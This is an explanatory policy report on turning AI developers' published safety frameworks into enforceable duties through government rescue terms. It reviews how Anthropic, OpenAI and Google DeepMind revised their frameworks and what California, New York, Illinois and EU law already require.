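# Making an AI developer's safety framework binding in the terms of a government rescue

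## Safety frameworks and government rescues

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how it will respond to the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The developer writes the framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the text.

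A government rescue is a loan, a guarantee or a share purchase that keeps a failing company going. Governments can attach conditions to a rescue through a contract that the company cannot change on its own. A government that rescued a large AI developer could therefore use the contract to make the developer's safety framework an enforceable duty. The terms would be awkward to draft because developers wrote their frameworks to be revised, and often put the most important promises in words ("significantly", "meaningful") that a court or an auditor would struggle to apply.

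### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published theirs by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

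Most safety frameworks start from a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers duties once a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release a model with such a capability until it has reduced the risk enough. A "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

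The developer runs evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, to find out whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the framework requires safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone who stole a copy run the model without the developer's restrictions. Others limit what users can get the released model to do. Finally, the framework sets out who inside the company reads the results, who signs off, and who tells the board. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group approves the account of how each kind of harm might come about, and the thresholds are based on that account.

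METR counted nine elements across the twelve texts as they stood in December 2025 (developers have revised some of them since):

| Element | Frameworks that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
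| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies provided for revising the text, and only eight set conditions for halting development. A contract that bound a developer to "its framework" would therefore impose quite different obligations on different companies. The wording also varies. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility. xAI relies on numerical benchmarks, which sound firmer, but says only that it "may utilize" these thresholds and procedures. Even a strong contract holding xAI to that wording would not oblige it to use them.

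### One commitment, from test result to consequence

The core of most frameworks is the if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will do Y before going further. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published an example in 2024. It applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice out of it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

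Suppose a developer has just trained a new model. It cannot run the decisive experiment, because that would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so it starts with a much easier test and asks the model chemistry and biology questions. If the model does worse than people working without a good language model, staff can argue that it is nowhere near the threshold, and the release goes ahead.

A good score is less conclusive, because the model may have memorised similar questions, or may know the textbook but still give poor advice on practical laboratory work. The developer can then pay for a slower test, in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of weapon production but use a harmless substitute. Tests can also underestimate a model, since one that looks weak may do far better with other prompts, further training or extra tools. For these reasons, a developer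 can leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the model is near the threshold.

If the developer concludes that its model is near a dangerous capability threshold, it has to build the safeguards and check them, for instance by hiring an outside team to attack them and accepting them only if the team fails. If the safeguards cannot be ready in time, the developer should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

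Under its safety framework, the developer alone decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model, what counts as near a capability threshold, and when the safeguards are good enough. If it releases the model even though the safeguards fall short, it faces bad publicity and perhaps some resignations, apart from what state and EU law now require. Rescue terms could add a default, meaning a breach that gives the government the remedies listed in the agreement. They could also name a compliance judge, the person or body whose finding on compliance counts.

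### How rescue terms bind

The 2008 financial crisis provides an example of each form of rescue. The Federal Reserve opened special lending facilities, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guaranteed bank debt, and the Treasury committed capital to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

A condition binds through ordinary contract law. The company promises to do certain things in return for the money, and the agreement lists what follows if it does not. What the government can threaten depends a good deal on the form of the rescue:

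- With a loan, the government can hold back the next instalment, raise the interest rate or demand early repayment.
- With a guarantee, the government has promised an outside lender that it will pay if the developer does not. That lender has done nothing wrong when the developer skips a test, and would hardly accept a guarantee that lapsed for such a reason. The safety duties therefore need a separate agreement between the government and the developer, with remedies such as higher fees or a refusal to cover new debt.
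- With a share purchase there is nothing to repay. The government needs rights written into the deal, such as a veto over certain decisions, board seats, or an option to sell the shares back at a set price.

The duties normally end when the agreement does. A developer that finds them burdensome can end them sooner by repaying early or refinancing with private money, unless the agreement sets a minimum period.

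The government's bargaining power is greatest before it pays, when the company needs cash within weeks and has no other offer. Accepting a safety condition is then a small burden compared with collapse. Once the government has paid, public funds depend on the company's survival, and calling in the loan could cause the collapse that the rescue was meant to prevent. The company's managers know this, so they would not believe a threat to call in the loan over a late evaluation report. This is a reason to pay in instalments and to agree on smaller penalties at the start.

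The government's bargaining advantage is limited even before it pays. If officials have said publicly that the economy could not withstand the company's failure, their threat to refuse a rescue is weak.

A government can help a company without signing any agreement with it. The law professor Cheryl Block divided bailouts into overt ones, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief or looser regulation. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that covert support for AI has already begun. They cite a permitting bill that the Senate passed, relief from securities rules for some data-centre debt, and a White House request in November 2026 for limits on liability after cyber incidents. The word "bailout" is debatable, since much of this would also help healthy companies. Whatever it is called, relief of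 this kind gives the government no contract in which to write safety terms, and a developer that gets enough of it has less need of a loan that comes with such terms.

### Where things stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no news outlet had reported that a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models) had received a government rescue or formally asked for one. The closest thing to a request came in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark after a public outcry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* recounts that weeks later he wrote that AI investment made up half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk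 recession: "We can't afford to go backwards." His two statements are in tension, and a company hoping for a rescue would give more weight to the later one.

Public ownership has also been discussed for companies that were not failing. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had weighed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the idea as a way to share the benefits of AI. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz notes with alarm that in November President Trump floated a federal stake in the chip maker Nvidia.

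Markets fell in the autumn. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its shares fell by more than 12% on November 20 after a report that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into its accounting. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and they had since fallen by more than 20%, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'*. Part of the decline was specific to Nvidia, since Huang had resigned over a personal scandal that also involved national security. But lenders were nervous about other companies too. Horowitz cites yields of nearly 18% on some bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud provider with about $50 billion of debt.

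The change made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late autumn it was struggling to complete a round of up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. Four such quarters would total $54 billion, a rough guide to the size of a rescue loan, although the loss includes share-based pay, which uses no cash. None of this amounts to insolvency. Investors had committed $122 billion in March, and OpenAI closed a first part of the new round, about $11 billion, on November 6, as Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار* reports.

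The organised position in Congress is against any rescue. Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution on October 29, 2026, joined by eleven other Democrats (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead*, 2026). In the draft text, Casar (2026) rejects using emergency Federal Reserve lending, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, capital infusions or debt guarantees to rescue insolvent AI firms, which he argues should go through ordinary bankruptcy.

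The measure, H.Res. 1642, is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*) and lapses when the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027. Its backers will then be in a stronger position, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Adam Schiff planned a similar Senate resolution, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), but by early December there was no report that he had filed it.

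### The case against any rescue, and why terms still matter

Matthew Scherer, writing for the Open Markets Institute, makes the fullest argument against a rescue. He observes that defenders of past bailouts argued that a company was important, that its failure could spread, or that it was not to blame for its troubles. He thinks AI companies fail these tests. In his view, the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and a technology company's collapse would not spread as a bank's does. He argues that other policies could deal better with the harm from a crash, and that a bailout would damage trust in government and encourage more reckless bets.

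In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, goes further and wants Democrats to rule out public money "under any circumstance". Two of its staff, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (2026) that Democrats could build a lasting majority out of an AI crash, but only if they refuse to rescue the industry. These sources overlap (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also write together), so they should not count as independent findings. Horowitz, however, also opposes a bailout, arguing from the right in Blaze Media.

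Scherer's claim about contagion is the one most open to doubt. Casar, who is on Scherer's side, warns in his resolution that an AI collapse could do as much damage as the 2008 crisis, or more. A government that believed this during a panic might well pay for a rescue, whatever the House had resolved.

A government has reason to prepare rescue terms before a crisis. By Scherer's account, officials in 2008 did not recognise the danger until the financial system was already failing, then pushed money through with little public input and on conditions very favourable to the companies. Casar likewise complains that the money came without serious accountability or reform. Both complaints concern the terms as well as the decision to pay. Refusing a rescue would not settle the safety question, because in a bankruptcy the models are assets for sale, and a buyer does not take on the seller's voluntary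 safety policy merely by buying them.

Opponents can fairly object that a ready-made set of safety conditions could make a bailout politically easier, because politicians could present it as a safety measure, and that the conditions would not remove the incentive to take reckless risks. But managers would be less inclined to ask for a rescue if they hated its terms. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

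A drafter who decides to include safety terms can use three designs, alone or combined. A fixed-version clause binds the developer to one dated text of its framework. An approval clause lets the developer revise the text but requires the government's consent for specified kinds of change. Minimum requirements are duties that the government writes itself and that apply regardless of what the framework contains.

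## How developers have revised their frameworks

Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, Google DeepMind issued four between May 2024 and April 2026, and OpenAI has issued two. A contract that binds a developer to "its framework" has to name one of these texts or specify what happens when the text changes. Either way, the drafter needs to know what each revision changed, and the developer's announcement is often an unreliable source for this.

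### How much changes, and how much developers announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how the twelve developers with published frameworks have revised them. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, assembled 43 framework files, a list of nine companion documents, and any changelog, announcement or redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit) that a developer had published to explain a revision. Seven of the twelve developers had issued more than one version.

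The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, which together yielded 710 commitments. It counts as a commitment any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that covered the same practice. He or she then recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding list of recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no predecessor as additions.

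A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strict the requirement is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta's changelog meets that test for its high-risk models, because it gives the old measure ("Do not release") and the new one ("Deploy with mitigations"). Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. That change is partially announced, because the company's changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". A change is silent if the account does not mention it at all.

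If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the two measures are:

$$\text{strict rate}=\frac{P+S}{A+P+S}\qquad\text{lenient rate}=\frac{S}{A+P+S}$$

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision. The other four, all xAI's, came with none. Of the 392 material changes in the eight pairs, developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of changes that went unannounced is therefore 64% (252/392) under the strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 30% (118/392) under the lenient rate, which does not.

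Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Developers also added 173 commitments, and when these are included in the total, the share falls to about 48%. Both percentages give every change equal weight, although a new duty to publish a report hardly makes up for a lost promise to pause.

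Developers also left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings, by 70% to 52% on the strict measure. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal (33% and 30%). So developers usually pointed to the part of the framework they had loosened, but often didn't make clear whether the change weakened or strengthened it. Readers could have found that out by comparing the two versions, but not from the announcement alone.

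The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of the author. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, helped with the first pass and carried out three re-runs. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.92 or higher against the final codes on whether a change was material and which way it went. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate barely moved (67% to 64%). The finding about direction is therefore much more reliable than the lenient rate. The study also has no comparison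 group, so it is unclear whether 64% is high for documents of this kind, and an unannounced change is not evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

Redlines disclosed changes more fully than prose summaries did. Anthropic made five material changes when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, and its redline marked all five. Its prose summaries announced two of them only partially or not at all. But a redline does not show which edits matter or whether they loosen the framework. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, and a rescue agreement could easily require this.

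Version numbers are not fully reliable. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta used one of these edits to narrow the scope of its entire framework, which no longer covered models that matched the frontier without exceeding it. An agreement that binds a developer to "version 1.1" should therefore attach the document itself.

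These are the counts for the three developers with the most capable models, in the revisions that Zhu traced in full:

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
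| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for its models' capabilities. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced that sentence with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the framework could approve the interim measures.

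Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead describes the 2024 revision as keeping the company's commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Both readings have some merit. The interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the standard ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also still opened with the pledge, and it contained a narrower promise to pause training if a new model matched one that needed stricter security, until that security was ready.

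The next change concerned whom that stricter security had to stop. Anthropic calls its stricter safeguards ASL-3 and built them mainly against people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. On May 14, 2025, shortly before it first applied them, it amended a footnote about insiders. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the only insiders the standard had until then excluded from those it had to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and published a redline. But an employee with access is one of the more obvious routes by which model weights could leave a company, and Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the month it first had to meet it. The timing suggests, but does not prove,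 that the old wording would have been hard to satisfy.

Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in version 3.0, of February 24, 2026. It split its old promises into a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. For AI that could automate much of AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even users backed by a major state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review, but it does not promise to stop development. Its remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors.

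Anthropic announced this shift openly and explained it at length, but according to Zhu, its account omits two other changes. The rewrite also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved the commitments on security audits to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In the older text, Anthropic promised independent validation of its risk assessments and tests by outside experts. In the compliance document, it writes more loosely that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's objection that the compliance document has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally.

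Anthropic also added duties to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to obtain an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and withholds important details. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewer.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 materially changed 32 existing commitments, weakening or removing 30 of them. The best known of these changes lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI listed that change in its twelve-item changelog.

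Zhu identifies two other changes that the changelog omits. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but version 2 leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, models derived from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote covers smaller models trained to imitate the original, compressed copies, and versions with further training. Covering versions with further training is a concern because that training can make a weak model far more capable.

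In August 2026 OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Zhu's list of versions, compiled in September, includes none later than version 2, so a government drafting rescue terms that autumn would have been working from a text that OpenAI no longer fully endorsed.

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in version 3.0 of its framework, released in September 2025, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Under version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates".

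The other two edits arguably matter more than the removal of "2x", which has attracted the attention. The "2x" was only an example, and Zhu's own coding rules treat items listed after "e.g." as illustrations that do not alter the commitment. "Historical rates" has no dates, so the developer can choose the baseline. Without "can", the wording covers a model that has already accelerated research but appears to exclude one that could do so and has not yet. That is a serious loss, because a safety threshold is meant to trigger action before the acceleration happens.

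The same revision replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function" and made updates to the written case for a model's safety optional rather than required ("may be updated if deemed necessary"). The company's announcement did not make any of the 17 weakenings in version 3.0 fully clear. By contrast, version 3.1, of April 2026, contained more strengthenings than weakenings.

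The newest versions that Zhu lists are these:

| Developer | Framework | Separate governance or compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework 2 (July 24, 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 15, 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 28, 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 17, 2026) | none listed |

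The last column matters to a drafter because a developer can move a commitment from one document to the other. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of its compliance document, so outsiders cannot check its published list of changes against them.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

All three developers have made part of their frameworks depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's clause releases the company from duties by letting it adjust its own safeguards in response to a competitor's unprotected model. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk that model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

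Anthropic wrote its clauses as positive commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to copy it, but will not necessarily delay.

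Anthropic has not promised to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Nor has it promised to delay when it is uncertain about its rivals, because both of its promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies' models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. As a procedural check, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead.

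If a rescue contract copied any of these clauses, the developer's duty to the government would depend on the conduct of companies that had not signed the contract. Whoever judged compliance would need information about competitors' unreleased models, which the rescued developer could not supply.

### When the text stays and its reading changes

A developer can also loosen a commitment by reinterpreting it, without changing the text. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the tests that its framework named as placeholders. It later acknowledged in the version history that the framework could be read as requiring a formal revision first. It chose the other reading and removed the ambiguity in the next version. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026 was also about the meaning of unchanged wording.

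Some edits fall between the two. Version 3.0 set Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1 and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily produce twice the progress, so a model could meet the productivity test and fall well short of the other. Anthropic may always have intended the first meaning, but the edit ruled out the reading that would probably have triggered its duties sooner.

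By July the threshold was much more detailed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. Either models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. To illustrate doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. At twice that pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

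On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, the company had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

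The two statements are compatible under version 3.4, where expected progress is enough. Under version 3.0, a particular model had to be able to produce the acceleration, and Mythos 5.2 probably could not. A government that had bound Anthropic to the February text might therefore have found in November that no threshold had been met, even though one had been met under the company's current policy. On this point, the later wording was more protective.

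### The developers' defence

Anthropic has given the longest defense of its revisions. When it announced version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which leaves the level of risk unclear, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials produce results.

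It also argued that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards its old framework implied for the most capable models. RAND, a research organisation, has described the security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

The central argument, though, was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes a spokesperson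 as saying that the company had expected from the beginning to revise the policy rapidly.

There is some evidence that early rules were clumsy. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because its teams used the extra time to test the models better. It then extended the interval to six months. Under a contract that treated the three-day delay as a default, Anthropic would have been penalized for better testing. The episode could also worry someone drafting such a contract, because the developer missed a deadline and then doubled the interval.

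Outside commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's openness makes up for the weaker commitments in version 3.0. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but thinks that the company broke promises people had relied on and that this makes later agreements between developers and governments harder. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, disagrees and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

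The argument about rivals explains why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and its promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise to pause in anticipation of it.

The argument about competition is much weaker for the smaller changes. Anthropic would not have fallen behind by keeping a list of capabilities to investigate, and Google DeepMind would have lost no time by continuing to name its councils. OpenAI might have lost a little time by giving governments access before a release, and protection against insiders does slow researchers down, so competition may have played some part in those two changes. Still, keeping either measure seems unlikely to have let a careless rival set the pace for the industry.

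If a threshold is ambiguous, rewriting it makes more sense than dropping the duty attached to it. Anthropic says it had applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases. If vagueness was the problem, the revised wording should have been more exact. Anthropic's threshold for automated research did become more exact, but Google DeepMind removed the dates and the only number from its own.

The point about impossible safeguards deserves more weight, because a government gains little from a contractual duty that no company could perform. But that point concerned capability levels Anthropic had not yet reached. The company found the safeguards for the level it had reached feasible "at reasonable costs".

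Anthropic can point to at least one success with non-binding goals. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026. The company judged its own success, and it could have changed the goal without breaking any commitment if it had fallen short.

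A rescue agreement would also run into the problem of rivals, because it would bind only the company that took the money. If that company had to pause, its competitors could continue. In versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. No developer can arrange that alone, but a government that can afford the rescue can also pass laws that cover the companies that did not need one.

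## What existing law already enforces

Safety frameworks began as voluntary, but since January 2026 California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks, and most large developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to doing so through a framework.

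| Law | Text that binds | Who may change it | Who enforces | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (from January 2026) | The developer's own framework | The developer, which must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
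| Illinois SB 315 (framework duty from January 2028) | Same | Same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The act's duties and, for companies that signed the Code, their own framework | The developer, which must keep a changelog and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

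### The state laws

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models used only inside the company.

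The act sets no threshold and requires no specific safeguard, so a company whose framework promises very little complies as long as it keeps those promises.

The developer can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Zhu points out that the act does not define "material modification". A company can also justify a revision without listing what it changed.

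The act also leaves unclear which version of the framework binds the developer during those 30 days. Suppose a developer drops a promise on March 1, releases a model on March 10 that the old version would have barred, and publishes the new version on March 30. The developer will argue that the new version was already in force on March 10. The attorney general can reply that the act requires a developer to both follow and publish its framework, so an unpublished version cannot replace the published one. A rescue agreement can avoid this dispute by stating that no change takes effect until the government has received it.

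The penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter is roughly $6 million an hour, so California's maximum penalty equals about ten minutes of losses. The act has no rule for counting violations, so an attorney general could perhaps count every skipped test separately, but the penalties for a hundred violations would still total less than OpenAI loses in a day.

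SB 53's penalty section gives the attorney general no power to stop a release. A court order may still be possible, because California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices and SB 53 preserves existing remedies. But a prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that a developer's loosely worded promises justify halting a product launch.

New York copied most of California's requirements. In the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and the developer has 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and it may consider one that would require developers to send it their frameworks. Such a rule would help because none of the three state laws expressly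 requires a developer to keep old versions of its framework online.

The RAISE Act was much stronger when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced this state-set minimum with a duty to follow whatever framework the developer had written. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

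### Audits, from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, and failing to do so is a violation. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

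The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, which in practice mostly means whether it follows its own framework. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that had weakened its framework the month before. An adverse report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, because the attorney general still has to sue.

Illinois officials will also see less than the auditor does. The developer must give the auditor unredacted copies of everything it publishes under the act, though it can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The state receives a redacted report, but a government lending tens of billions of dollars could reasonably insist on the full one.

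Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

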